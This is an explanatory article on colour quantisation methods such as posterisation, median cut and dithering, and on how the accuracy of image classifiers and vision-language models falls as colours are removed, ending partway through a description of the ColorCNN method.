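# How image classifiers and people recognise pictures with few colours and little detail

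## What does colour quantisation do to an image?

Colour quantisation reduces an image to a small, fixed number of colours. Photographers and printers once did something similar in the darkroom to make posters, so the simplest digital version is called posterisation. Graphics programmers adopted the technique because early displays could show only a few colours at once. Modern screens don't have this limit, but colour quantisation is still used in GIF files, stylised graphics and experiments on image recognition. A photograph with only a few colours looks like a poster or a cartoon. People can usually still name what it shows, but image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a set of categories, often get it wrong.

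### Pixels, channels and posterisation

A digital photograph is a grid of small squares called pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue light, and these make up the image's three channels. Each number takes 8 bits and runs from 0 to 255, so a pixel takes 24 bits and can have any of 2^24 (16,777,216) colours. Black is (0, 0, 0), white is (255, 255, 255), and any other three equal numbers give a grey.

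An ordinary photograph uses only a fraction of that range. A typical one may contain hundreds of thousands of distinct colours, according to Celebi's survey of the field, *Forty years of color quantization* (2023). Small images contain far fewer. In *Dataset Color Quantization*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give a figure of only a few thousand for an image of 256 × 256 pixels. The three channels also tend to rise and fall together, so the colours of a natural scene cluster along the line from black to white. A short palette (the list of colours a quantised image may use) can therefore represent a photograph well. In one of Celebi's examples, a widely used test photograph of peppers looks quite good with 64 colours and indistinguishable from the original with 256.

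Posterisation rounds each channel separately to a few evenly spaced levels. If b is the number of bits to keep out of 8, a channel value v becomes

q(v) = floor(v / 2^(8−b)) × 2^(8−b)

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. At b = 2 the step between levels is 64, and the only values left are 0, 64, 128 and 192. Take the pixel (200, 120, 37), a light brownish orange. Dividing 200 by 64 gives 3.125, which rounds down to 3, and 3 × 64 is 192. The green value, 120, gives 1.875, which rounds down to 1 and so becomes 64. The blue value is below 64 and drops to 0. The new pixel is (192, 64, 0), a redder and stronger orange. Red lost 8 units and green lost 56, so the hue has moved as well as the brightness.

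Rounding down also darkens the picture. White becomes a light grey of 192 at 2 bits per channel and a middle grey of 128 at 1 bit. Celebi points out that using the midpoint of each interval would give a smaller average error, but the lower end is popular because it is quick to compute. Some programs stretch the remaining levels so that white stays white, so two experiments "at 2 bits" may use slightly different pictures.

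The rounding turns smooth shading into flat bands. Suppose a grey strip 256 pixels wide runs from black to white, one step brighter at each pixel. After posterisation at b = 2, the first 64 pixels have the value 0, the next 64 have the value 64, then come 64 pixels at 128 and 64 at 192. Neighbouring pixels differed by 1 everywhere in the original, but now they are identical within each band and differ by 64 at the three edges between bands. These new edges are called false contours. In photographs, they mostly appear in sky, water and skin, where colour changes slowly over a large area.

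The same rounding can also remove real edges. A door of grey 120 is easy to see in a wall of grey 70, but at 2 bits per channel both values round down to 64 and the door disappears. Patches of grey 127 and 128, which nobody could tell apart, become 64 and 128. Two greys are certain to stay distinct only if they differ by at least 64. An edge between closer greys survives only if a rounding threshold falls between them.

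### Bits per channel and bits per pixel

In this literature, "bits" can mean bits per channel or bits per pixel, and confusing the two leads to large errors. The *posterize* function in PyTorch, a standard software library for training networks, takes the number of bits to keep in each channel. *Learning to Structure an Image with Few Colors* (Hou, Zheng and Gould, 2020) uses bits per pixel, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of colours in the palette. One bit per channel leaves two levels in each of three channels, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 colours, or 3 bits per pixel. One bit per pixel gives only two colours. "Four bits" can therefore mean 4,096 colours if counted per channel, or 16 if counted per pixel.

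The table gives the size, before file compression, of an image with 224 × 224 pixels (50,176 in total), a common input size for classifiers.

| Image | Colours available | Bits per pixel | Raw size in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 bits per channel | 16,777,216 | 24 | 1,204,224 |
| Posterised, 4 bits per channel | 4,096 | 12 | 602,112 |
| Posterised, 2 bits per channel | 64 | 6 | 301,056 |
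| Posterised, 1 bit per channel | 8 | 3 | 150,528 |
| Palette of four colours | 4 | 2 | 100,352 |
| Palette of two colours | 2 | 1 | 50,176 |

An image with its own palette must also store that palette, but two 24-bit colours add only 48 bits. The raw size is only an upper limit on the information in a picture, because a large flat area holds very little information at any setting.

Colour quantisation is separate from quantising a network's weights, though the names are confusingly similar. In weight quantisation, engineers store the numbers inside a trained network with fewer bits so that it runs faster and takes less memory. This doesn't change the images that go into the network.

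### Palettes fitted to the image

Posterisation uses the same fixed palette for every photograph, regardless of the photograph's own colours. If each channel keeps the same number of bits, the palette can also have only certain sizes, such as 8, 64 or 512 colours. Palette methods avoid both limits by choosing colours to suit each image.

*Median cut color quantization algorithm* (Celebi and Pérez-Delgado, 2026) describes the task in two phases. The first designs a palette of K colours, and the second gives each pixel the nearest colour in that palette. The usual measure of nearness is squared distance, the sum of the squared differences in red, green and blue. The best palette has the smallest total squared distance over all pixels. Finding it exactly is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods look for a good approximation.

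Median cut, which Paul Heckbert devised in an undergraduate thesis in 1980, is the most widely used of them. It treats each colour as a point in a space with red, green and blue axes, and starts with all the image's colours in one group. At each step it finds the group with the widest spread along any axis and splits it at the median on that axis. After K − 1 splits there are K groups, and the average colour of each goes into the palette.

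A toy image of six pixels shows how median cut differs from posterisation. Three pixels belong to a yellow flower: (250, 200, 40), (240, 190, 50) and (230, 180, 30). The other three belong to the sky behind it: (60, 120, 220), (70, 130, 230) and (80, 140, 240). Red spans 190 units, green 80 and blue 210, so median cut splits the pixels along the blue axis, and the median falls in the wide gap between 50 and 220. The two averages are (240, 190, 40) and (70, 130, 230), a reasonable yellow and blue. Posterisation to 1 bit per channel does worse, even though it has more colours available. All three flower pixels become a dull (128, 128, 0). The sky pixel with a green value of 120 falls below the threshold of 128 and turns navy, while the other two are above it and turn teal.

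Median cut can divide colours poorly because it splits each group at the median, which puts about half the colours on each side even where the natural gap lies elsewhere. It also splits the group with the widest spread, which is not always the one with the most error. Rare colours can drop out when the palette is small. When Celebi used median cut to reduce a photograph of two parrots to 16 colours, the teal in both birds disappeared, the feathers lost their texture and false contours appeared across the background. With 256 colours, only faint contours remained.

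The octree method, another common choice, works by merging colours. It divides the cube of all possible colours into eight smaller cubes, each of those into eight more, and so on down to single colours. As the program reads the image, it adds each new colour to this tree, and whenever the tree holds more than K colours, it merges a set of close neighbours into their average. The octree spreads error more evenly over the picture than methods that split, but its average error is larger.

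Whatever the method, an index map and a palette define the quantised image. The index map gives every pixel a number from 1 to K, and the palette gives the colour for each number. Hou and colleagues write the index map as M and the palette as T, so the colour at position (u, v) is entry M(u, v) of T. In the toy image the index map is 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. Changing palette entry 1 from yellow to pink would recolour the flower without moving its outline. A palette of 64 colours still carries a good deal of information about what things look like, but with two colours nearly all the information a viewer can use is in the index map. Hou and colleagues therefore trained a network to choose the index map so that a classifier could still recognise the picture.

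### Dithering

Dithering scatters dots of the available colours so that, from a distance, the eye blends them into shades the palette does not have. Newspapers use a related method to print grey photographs in black ink. The standard digital version, Floyd–Steinberg dithering, works through the image pixel by pixel and passes each pixel's rounding error to neighbours it has not reached yet. The pixel to the right gets 7/16 of the error, the one directly below gets 5/16, the one below and to the left gets 3/16, and the one below and to the right gets 1/16.

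Without dithering, a patch of uniform grey with value 100 becomes solid black when it is reduced to black (0) and white (255), because 100 is nearer to 0. Dithering also makes the first pixel black, but it passes on the error of 100 to nearby pixels. The pixel to the right receives 7/16 of the error, or 43.75, which raises its value from 100 to 143.75. That is nearer to white, so the pixel becomes 255 and passes on a negative error. The patch becomes a speckle of black and white whose average is close to the original grey.

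The benefit of dithering depends heavily on the size of the palette. Celebi and Pérez-Delgado compared median cut with and without dithering on a photograph of colouring pencils. With 4 colours, dithering restored whole pencil bodies that otherwise merged into their surroundings. With 16, it softened some of the false contours but added visible noise to the pencils and the background, and with 64 or 256 it made almost no difference. Celebi lists false textures and blurred edges among the side effects. People looking from a normal distance tend to overlook fine speckle, but a classifier works on the pixel values, where the speckle adds a pattern that was not in the scene. Experiments with and without dithering are therefore different tests, even when the number of colours is the same.

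### What goes and what stays

Colour quantisation removes smooth gradients early, and with them much of the shading that makes a ball look round rather than like a disc. It also removes low-contrast texture such as fur, bark, feathers and skin, which depends on small differences between neighbouring pixels that rounding wipes out. Weak edges vanish, as the door did above. Large regions of distinct colour and strong outlines remain, and the outlines stay as sharp as before because the grid of pixels does not change. Blur, by contrast, keeps gradients and destroys fine detail of every kind, so a zebra's stripes survive quantisation much better than heavy blur.

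How much is lost depends on the palette. The peppers image in Celebi's survey kept its overall quality with as few as 5 bits per channel, although one study in the survey found that viewers stop noticing artefacts only at about 7.4 bits. Hou, Zheng and Gould (2022), in *Learning to Structure an Image with Few Colors and Beyond*, observed that median cut with two colours keeps some of the outlines of objects but usually loses the fine texture. A heavily quantised photograph has therefore lost detail and gained hard edges, and either change may cause a classifier to make mistakes.

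### Other ways to simplify a picture

The same experiments also use several other kinds of simplified image, each with different information removed. Greyscale conversion replaces the three channels with one weighted sum, commonly 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. The orange pixel (200, 120, 37) becomes a grey of 134. The conversion removes hue but keeps up to 256 levels of brightness, which preserve nearly all the shading, texture and edges.

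Thresholding turns every pixel brighter than some cut-off white and the rest black, which is in effect colour quantisation with a fixed palette of two. The boundaries in the resulting two-tone image follow the lighting rather than the objects. A face lit from one side, for example, splits into a white patch and a black one, and the black patch may merge with a dark background.

A silhouette also has only two tones, but making one requires knowing where the object is. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, filled each object in solid black on a white background, which keeps the outer contour and removes everything inside it. They made their edge images with a Canny edge detector, a program that marks places where brightness changes abruptly. These images resemble line drawings, but a person drawing leaves out unimportant lines and adds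 helpful ones, while the detector marks a shadow or a crease the same way it marks the rim of a cup.

Edge-preserving smoothing produces the most cartoon-like image. It averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour but not across strong edges, which flattens texture inside regions and keeps their borders sharp. It doesn't limit the number of colours and it preserves gradual changes in colour, so it produces few false contours. Many cartoon filters smooth an image this way and then quantise it.

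Geirhos and colleagues also defined silhouette, shape and texture. A silhouette is the bounding contour of an object in two dimensions. Shape is broader and covers all the contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline. A texture is an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so any part looks much like any other. A picture filled with rows of bottles is a texture by this definition, although a single bottle is not.

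### How a classifier is tested

Most of the classifiers in this research learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, many of them closely related, such as breeds of dog. Experiments on colour quantisation often use smaller collections to save computing time. Hou and colleagues used four, including CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have ten categories each. Images in CIFAR-10 are only 32 × 32 pixels, while those in STL-10 are 96 × 96.

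The experiments use three kinds of model. Convolutional networks (CNNs), such as the well-known AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, process small local patches of an image and combine the results over many layers into larger patterns. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and compare all of them with one another, so they can relate distant parts of the image from their first layers on. Vision-language models are trained on images together with text, and can match an image to a caption or describe it. Testers usually give such a model a list of category names and take the best match, or ask it what the image shows.

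In the standard test, experimenters first train the network on ordinary photographs, adjusting its internal weights until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. They then freeze the weights and run the network on altered versions of photographs that were not used in training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-ranked answer is right, while top-5 accuracy also counts images for which the right answer is among the five highest-ranked. Because 1,000 categories are too many for people to choose from, Geirhos and colleagues gave their participants 16 everyday ones, such as cat, chair and truck, and translated the networks' answers into the same 16.

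Networks differ in how accurately they classify unaltered photographs, so comparisons often use relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. A network that falls from 80% to 40% and one that falls from 60% to 30% both have a relative accuracy of 0.5. Relative accuracy needs careful interpretation when there are few categories, because guessing alone keeps it noticeably above zero. A ResNet-18 trained by Hou and colleagues classified 94.6% of the original CIFAR-10 images correctly. If quantisation reduced it to guessing, it would still get one image in ten right, for a relative accuracy of about 0.11. With 1,000 categories, guessing would give a relative accuracy of almost zero. Geirhos and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal starting points by using only object images that all four of their networks had classified correctly before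 any alteration.

It also matters whether experimenters quantise the training images or the test images. Usually, they train networks on unaltered photographs and test them on quantised images. Yu and colleagues do the reverse, which measures how much a network can learn from few colours rather than how well a network trained only on photographs performs when colours are removed.

A low score in the standard test has at least two possible explanations. The alteration may have removed the information the network relied on, or it may have left that information in a form absent from the training images. The second is domain shift, a difference in kind between training and test images, and Geirhos and colleagues name it as a confound in their own results on silhouettes and edge images. Domain shift is harder to judge in vision-language models, because the web pages they learn from usually include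 posters, cartoons and drawings alongside photographs. For networks trained on photographs alone, one check is to train a second network on quantised images and test it on others of the same kind. If the second network succeeds where the first failed, the information had survived quantisation.

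## How much accuracy do classifiers lose as colours are removed?

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs loses little accuracy when the test images have 64 colours, and most of it when they have two. The fullest measurements come from Hou and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in 100 categories. The network classified 76.4% of the unaltered test images correctly. They then used median cut to reduce the number of colours in the test images, and tested the network again without retraining it. Accuracy was 70.8% with 64 colours (6 bits per pixel), 66.2% with 32, 57.8% with 16, 44.0% with 8, 26.1% with 4 and 10.2% with 2.

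The losses grow as the palette shrinks. Going from 64 colours to 32 lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, while going from 8 to 4 lowered it by 17.9, more than any other halving. Relative accuracy was 0.93 at 64 colours, 0.58 at 8 and 0.13 at 2. Even with two colours, the network did about ten times better than guessing, which would get 1% right. Hou and colleagues explain both the drop and the remaining accuracy by domain shift. In their view, photographs and quantised images form two domains that look very different but overlap a little, and the network can still classify the images in the overlap.

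Class activation maps, which are heat maps of the regions that contribute most to a network's answer, illustrate the fall in accuracy. For a full-colour photograph of a dog, the map highlighted the head and body. As the palette shrank, the head dropped out of the map, then the body, and the network's answer was wrong. This is only one picture, but it is consistent with median cut removing fur and other fine texture.

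### Photographs with several objects, and stylised images

Two further tests with ResNet-18 produced flatter curves. The table gives all the results for median cut, in per cent.

| Colours | Bits per pixel | CIFAR-100 | Pascal VOC, all labels right | Pascal VOC, mean average precision | Stylised images, 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 26.1 | 18.0 | 39.6 | 59.3 |
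| 8 | 3 | 44.0 | 23.4 | 46.7 | 66.9 |
| 16 | 4 | 57.8 | 26.6 | 50.4 | 67.3 |
| 32 | 5 | 66.2 | 28.3 | 52.4 | 68.1 |
| 64 | 6 | 70.8 | 29.1 | 53.5 | 70.6 |
| Not quantised | 24 | 76.4 | 30.5 | 55.3 | 72.0 |

Photographs in Pascal VOC 2012 often show several objects, and the network has to name every category present. A photograph counts as correct only if the whole list is right, so accuracy is low even on the originals. Mean average precision is less strict. It measures how far photographs containing a given category, such as horses, come ahead of the others when ranked by the network's confidence that the category is present, averaged over all categories. With two colours, the network kept 31% of its original accuracy and 44% of its original mean average precision.

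The stylised images are photographs from 14 ImageNet categories, each repainted by a program in the style of some artwork. Hou and colleagues used them for both training and testing. The network kept 51% of its accuracy with two colours and 93% with eight, while the CIFAR-100 network needed 64 colours to keep 93%.

This is probably because repainting replaces much of an object's own colour and surface detail with the painter's, so a network trained on such images has to rely more on contours and larger patterns, which survive a small palette better. The comparison with CIFAR-100 is imperfect, though. With 14 categories, guessing scores 7%. Subtracting the guessing rate from both the quantised and the original scores still leaves 45% of the accuracy at two colours, against 12% on CIFAR-100, so guessing explains only a small part of the gap. Image size and the choice of categories may explain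 more. The Pascal VOC network's curve is also flatter than the one for CIFAR-100, even though it learned from ordinary photographs. A fair test would train a second network on plain photographs of the same 14 categories and measure its accuracy as those photographs are quantised.

### Larger photographs

CIFAR-100 images have only 1,024 pixels, and Hou and colleagues left out the full ImageNet because of its complexity. De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, give one result for photographs of normal size. They reduced each of 49,101 ImageNet photographs to 64 colours with k-means, which starts from 64 trial colours, assigns each pixel to the nearest one, changes each colour to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps. They then used these images to test 39 convolutional networks trained on unaltered images.

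Reducing the images to 64 colours lowered the accuracy of these networks by between 1.0 and 2.7 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 one, so the arrangement of a few colours can show far more. The table gives the top-1 accuracy, in per cent, of six of the networks. The EfficientNet networks range from the small B0 to the large B7, and NF-Net F5 is also large.

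| Network | Original | 64 colours | Greyscale | Blue channel only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7 | 54.7 | 32.6 | 0.9 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 9.6 |
| ResNet | 78.3 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 18.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8 | 74.2 | 66.5 | 18.0 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 79.7 | 61.6 |
| NF-Net F5 | 85.6 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 60.8 |

Additional training on images with tiny, deliberately misleading pixel changes somewhat reduced the loss. The eight EfficientNets trained this way lost only 1.0 to 1.3 points at 64 colours. Such training teaches a network to ignore small shifts in pixel values, and reducing an image to 64 colours produces mostly small shifts.

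Accuracy can depend more on which colours remain than on how many. De and Pedersen also converted the photographs to the duller range of colours that newspaper printing can reproduce. This lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 6.7 points, nearly four times as much as the reduction to 64 colours did. AlexNet's accuracy fell by 18.3 points.

The best figures for posterisation come from Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*. They rounded each channel to the nearest of a set of levels that spans the full range, so white stays white. MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, classified 69.7% of original ImageNet photographs correctly, 69.4% at 5 bits per channel and 68.0% at 4. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of another network, DenseNet, fell from 94.8% to 94.6% at 5 bits and 93.1% at 4. Even 4 bits per channel is a mild reduction in colour, because it still allows 4,096 colours, and Xu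 and colleagues found the reduced images hard to tell from the originals by eye.

Posterising handwritten digits all the way to black and white barely reduced accuracy. On MNIST, a standard collection of such digits, accuracy was 99.4% on the originals and 99.3% at 1 bit. A scanned digit is already nearly two-tone, so thresholding removes little from it. The number of colours a classifier needs therefore depends on how much of the picture's content is in its intermediate shades.

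Xu and colleagues used posterisation to protect networks from adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Posterisation to 4 bits per channel raised MobileNet's accuracy on such images from 3% to 52%. The protection fails against an attacker who takes it into account. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports a successful attack on every MNIST image tried, even at 1 bit.

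*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022), a standard set of robustness tests, includes colour quantisation at five strengths. Its first release applied them to 16,000 images of indoor scenes from Taskonomy. The designers chose the strengths by how similar an altered image stays to its original, so that colour quantisation would be about as severe as blur or noise. Because these strengths don't correspond directly to a number of colours, the results are hard to place on a curve like the one for CIFAR-100. The evidence for the steep part of that curve, below 64 colours, therefore still comes mainly from small images and small networks.

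### Why dithering does not help

Dithering can make a picture with very few colours look better to people. Hou and colleagues thought it might also preserve structure for networks, and compared median cut with and without it on four datasets and three classifiers. Dithering lowered accuracy. They attribute this to the way it spreads rounding errors without regard to what the picture shows, which does nothing to protect the parts that identify an object.

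That explains why dithering might fail to help, but not why it lowers accuracy. A plausible cause is the speckle, which people overlook but a classifier processes with the rest of the pixel values. Dithering does more harm to small images because it loses fine detail to gain tones, and an image 32 pixels wide has hardly any detail to lose. Blurring the dithered images slightly before classification, roughly as the eye does, would show how much of the harm comes from the speckle.

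At one and two bits per pixel, the classifiers did much worse on octree and median-cut images than on images from the quantiser that Hou and colleagues trained to keep objects recognisable. Unlike that quantiser, octree and median cut do not take into account where an object's edges are.

### Better classifiers do worse with two colours

Hou and colleagues tested three classifiers on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 images in 200 categories. On the full-colour images, AlexNet scored 50.9%, VGG-16 62.8% and ResNet-18 65.5%. When median cut reduced the test images to two colours, the order reversed, with AlexNet scoring 11.3%, VGG-16 10.2% and ResNet-18 6.2%. AlexNet kept 22% of its original accuracy and ResNet-18 only 9%. AlexNet and VGG-16 were only about one point apart on the two-colour images, so most of the reversal comes from ResNet-18.

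Hou and colleagues suggest that a stronger classifier transforms its input more. Each layer of a network turns the image into a new set of features, and a stronger network's features separate the categories better as long as the input resembles the training photographs. When the input is unfamiliar, these larger transformations may move the features further from the region where the network learned to tell categories apart. This "drift" explanation is reasonable, but they did not measure how far the features moved. Their three networks also differ in depth, filter size and number of weights, so the comparison can't show that strength is the cause.

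De and Pedersen's results count against a general rule that stronger networks do worse as images drift from what is familiar. When they removed the red and green channels, AlexNet's accuracy fell to 0.9%, the ResNet's to 18.6% and EfficientNet-B7's to 61.6%. The stronger networks did far better even though images in shades of blue are also very unfamiliar. They also stayed ahead at 64 colours.

The two-colour result may have a narrower cause, the loss of fine texture under median cut. Images from the learned quantiser suggest that AlexNet depends mainly on coarse outlines. If so, losing texture would hurt it less than ResNet-18, which would owe part of its advantage on photographs to that detail. This explanation fits both sets of results, because a blue image keeps its texture, but neither team tested it directly.

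### Loss of hue and loss of structure

Reducing a photograph to two colours removes both most of its hues and much of its structure, so the curves can't show which loss lowers accuracy. In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) altered hue while keeping most of the structure. They converted test images to greyscale with the usual weighted sum. In a separate test they swapped the channels, moving green values into the red channel, blue into green and red into blue. The orange pixel (200, 120, 37) from the earlier example becomes (120, 37, 200), a violet. Strawberries turn blue but keep their outline and seeds.

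The table shows ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on original, greyscale and channel-swapped test images, in that order. In the first results column, the network was trained on the dataset alone. In the second, it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. In the third, it also started from ImageNet weights, but was then trained on images with random colour changes and randomly swapped channels, and finally on ordinary images.

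| Test set | Trained from scratch | Started from ImageNet | ImageNet, then swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 59.1 / 29.9 / 22.9 | 61.4 / 34.1 / 31.5 | 60.2 / 37.8 / 45.8 |
| STL-10 | 70.3 / 64.1 / 52.5 | 88.1 / 80.6 / 73.5 | 87.2 / 84.0 / 85.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.9 / 19.4 / 15.5 | 47.5 / 24.4 / 22.0 | 44.2 / 25.8 / 32.1 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 61.4 / 12.4 / 6.0 | 77.4 / 31.0 / 17.6 | 71.5 / 45.4 / 69.9 |
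| Oxford Flowers | 92.0 / 16.9 / 9.7 | 97.4 / 64.8 / 56.3 | 97.2 / 85.4 / 96.2 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 68.6 / 47.8 / 31.8 | 88.5 / 72.1 / 61.6 | 87.2 / 77.7 / 85.8 |

The loss of accuracy from greyscale varies widely between datasets. The accuracy of a network trained from scratch on flowers fell from 92.0% to 16.9%, while one trained on the ten broad categories of STL-10 lost only about six points. Flower and bird species often differ mainly in colour, whereas aeroplanes and cats differ in many other ways too. Singh and colleagues also point out that the datasets with the smallest losses have the fewest categories, and they leave open whether the number of categories or their similarity matters more.

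Networks trained from scratch did worse on swapped channels than on greyscale in all six datasets. Studies of people find the same pattern, but with much smaller losses. The result seems odd for networks, because swapping channels can be reversed while converting to greyscale permanently discards hue. Singh and colleagues interpret it as evidence that wrong colours mislead a network. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that greyscale images are statistically closer to the originals. On STL-10, the distribution of channel values differed from the original by 0.06 for greyscale and 0.10 for swapped channels, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence.

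The third training method helps to separate the effect of missing information from that of unfamiliarity. After training with swapped channels, the flower network scored 96.2% on swapped images and 85.4% on greyscale ones, with almost no loss on ordinary photographs. The greyscale flowers therefore contained enough information for 85% accuracy, but the network trained from scratch could not use it, so most of its loss came from domain shift. In every dataset, the same training also reversed which of the two alterations reduced accuracy more, as one would expect if familiarity matters more than the amount of information left. In some cases it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, which fell from 77.4% to 71.5% for birds.

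Singh and colleagues repeated the test with BagNet-9, a network that classifies images from patches of 9 × 9 pixels without using their arrangement. It lost accuracy on greyscale images and even more on images with swapped colours, which suggests that colour matters even at this small scale. MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-121 followed the same pattern as ResNet-18, and Singh and colleagues concluded that dependence on colour comes more from the dataset than from the architecture.

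The ImageNet results of De and Pedersen qualify that conclusion. They tested all their networks on the same photographs, yet AlexNet kept 57% of its accuracy in greyscale and EfficientNet-B7 kept 94%. Within the EfficientNet family, greyscale accuracy rose steadily with size. Singh and colleagues compared fairly small networks with similar training, while De and Pedersen's differ in size, input resolution and training method. How useful colour is may well depend on the dataset, and how well a network classifies without it may well depend on the network's size and training.

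De and Pedersen's greyscale images also lose more structure than Singh's. They set saturation to zero in the HSV (hue, saturation, value) colour model, which gives each pixel a grey equal to its largest colour channel. The orange pixel becomes a grey of 200 instead of 134, and pure red, pure blue and white all become white. A red berry on a white plate would disappear, so part of the measured drop in accuracy comes from lost structure.

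In another test they set every hue to red and left saturation and value unchanged, which turns the orange pixel into (200, 37, 37). The ResNet scored 67.6%, almost the same as in greyscale. Its wrong answers tended to be categories that are red, such as pomegranate, red wine and meat market. With only the blue channel left, the networks often classified images as jellyfish or another underwater category. These errors show that the colour of the whole image can bias a network towards one category even when the outlines suggest another.

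Changed hue probably accounts for much of the accuracy lost with very small palettes. The ResNet on ImageNet lost 10.9 points in greyscale but only 1.8 with a palette of 64 colours. On CIFAR-100, Singh's network kept 51% of its accuracy in greyscale, about as much as Hou's kept with a palette of four to eight colours. The two networks were trained differently, so the match is only approximate. Testing a network trained on greyscale with greyscale photographs reduced to a few shades would measure the loss of structure separately.

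### Vision transformers and vision-language models

All the networks described so far are convolutional and date from 2021 or earlier. There is less evidence on newer kinds of model, and it deals more with hue than with the number of colours. In *True Colours*, a bachelor's thesis, de Rooij (2026) tested a vision transformer on paintings from the WikiArt collection. The transformer had already been trained on photographs. De Rooij kept its weights fixed and trained only a final layer to name a painting's artist, style or genre. When the paintings were shown in greyscale, it named the genre (portrait or landscape, for example) correctly for 58% of them, fairly close to its score on the originals. Its accuracy fell more for artist and style. A ResNet-50 trained in the same way gave similar results, slightly worse in nine of twelve comparisons, so the architecture made little difference here.

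*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the closest test of recent vision-language models. Its main comparison covers nine open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a test of visual understanding, about images with 49 kinds of alteration. Their accuracy averaged about 88% on unaltered images. Converting the images to greyscale lowered it by 3.2 points, as did swapping the colour channels. Inverting the colours, as in a photographic negative, lowered it by 10.1 points.

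These losses look small next to those of the older classifiers, but the tasks differ, because the models could answer about 41% of the questions correctly without the image, using the wording and the answer choices. Seeing the image raised their accuracy by about 47 points, and greyscale removed about 7% of that gain. This is a much smaller share than AlexNet lost on ImageNet, and comparable to the loss of EfficientNet-B7. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of reasoning, greyscale lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but the image had added only 12 points.

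Posterisation is one of the benchmark's 49 alterations and was tested at three strengths. Turning the image upside down lowered MMBench accuracy by 10.3 points, and only a resampling step, an elastic distortion and a zoom blur lowered it more at full strength. Even the strongest posterisation therefore lowered accuracy by less than 10.3 points on average. Solarisation, a related effect that inverts only the brighter pixels, lowered it by 5.6 points at its mildest setting.

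In general, alterations that displaced or resampled pixels did more harm than changes of colour, with losses of up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect that this is because these models cut an image into patches, and a distortion disturbs the pattern inside each patch while a change of brightness or colour mostly leaves it intact. If they are right, a palette of two colours could still be a serious problem for such models, because it erases detail inside the patches. No published test seems to have measured how steeply a current vision-language model's accuracy falls as the palette shrinks from 64 colours to two.

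## What must a two-colour image keep for a network to recognise it?

Median cut groups pixels by colour value alone, so a brown dog on brown earth can disappear when the palette has only two colours. Hou and colleagues trained a network called ColorCNN to keep such objects recognisable. It uses a classifier's errors to learn how to group the pixels.

### How ColorCNN redraws a photograph

ColorCNN starts with a U-Net, a network that condenses an image into a coarse summary and then expands it back to full size. Shortcuts in the network carry fine detail past the summary. A final layer then gives each pixel a probability for each of the C colours allowed. These probabilities depend on the pixel's surroundings as well as its own colour, so two pixels that start the same colour can be assigned different ones.

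Write x(u, v) for the original colour of the pixel at position (u, v), and m(u, v, c) for the probability that this pixel takes colour c. The index map M, the palette T and the finished image x̄ are then:

M(u, v) = the c for which m(u, v, c) is largest

T(c) = the sum of x(u, v) over all pixels with M(u, v) = c, divided by the number of those pixels

x̄(u, v) = T(M(u, v))

Each pixel is assigned its most probable colour, and each palette colour is the mean of the pixels assigned to it. The table shows an example with four grey pixels and C = 2.

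| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grey | 210 | 150 | 60 | 20 |
| Probability of colour 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Probability of colour 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Index map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finished image | 140 | 140 | 140 | 20 |
| Soft image used in training | 136 | 127 | 110 | 67 |
| Median cut, for comparison | 180 | 180 | 40 | 40 |

Colour 1 is the mean of 210, 150 and 60, which is 140, and pixel 4 keeps its own value of 20. Pixel 3, at 60, is closer to 20 than to 140, and median cut groups it with pixel 4. ColorCNN can group it with the brighter pixels instead, which would help if pixel 3 were a dark stripe on a cat and pixel 4 were the background.

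To train ColorCNN, Hou and colleagues first trained a classifier on ordinary photographs and froze its weights. They then ran the classifier on ColorCNN's images and adjusted ColorCNN to reduce the classifier's loss, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low probability. The adjustment requires knowing how a small change in each pixel's probabilities would affect the loss. Taking the most probable colour hides this, because raising pixel 3's probability from 0.60 to 0.61 changes nothing in the finished image. During training, ColorCNN therefore produces a soft image x̃, in which every pixel contributes to every palette colour:

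t(c) = the sum of m(u, v, c) × x(u, v) over all pixels, divided by the sum of m(u, v, c) over all pixels

x̃(u, v) = the sum of m(u, v, c) × t(c) over all colours

In the example, t(1) is 347 / 2.4, or about 144.6, and t(2) is 93 / 1.6, or about 58.1. Pixel 1 becomes 0.9 × 144.6 + 0.1 × 58.1, which is about 136.

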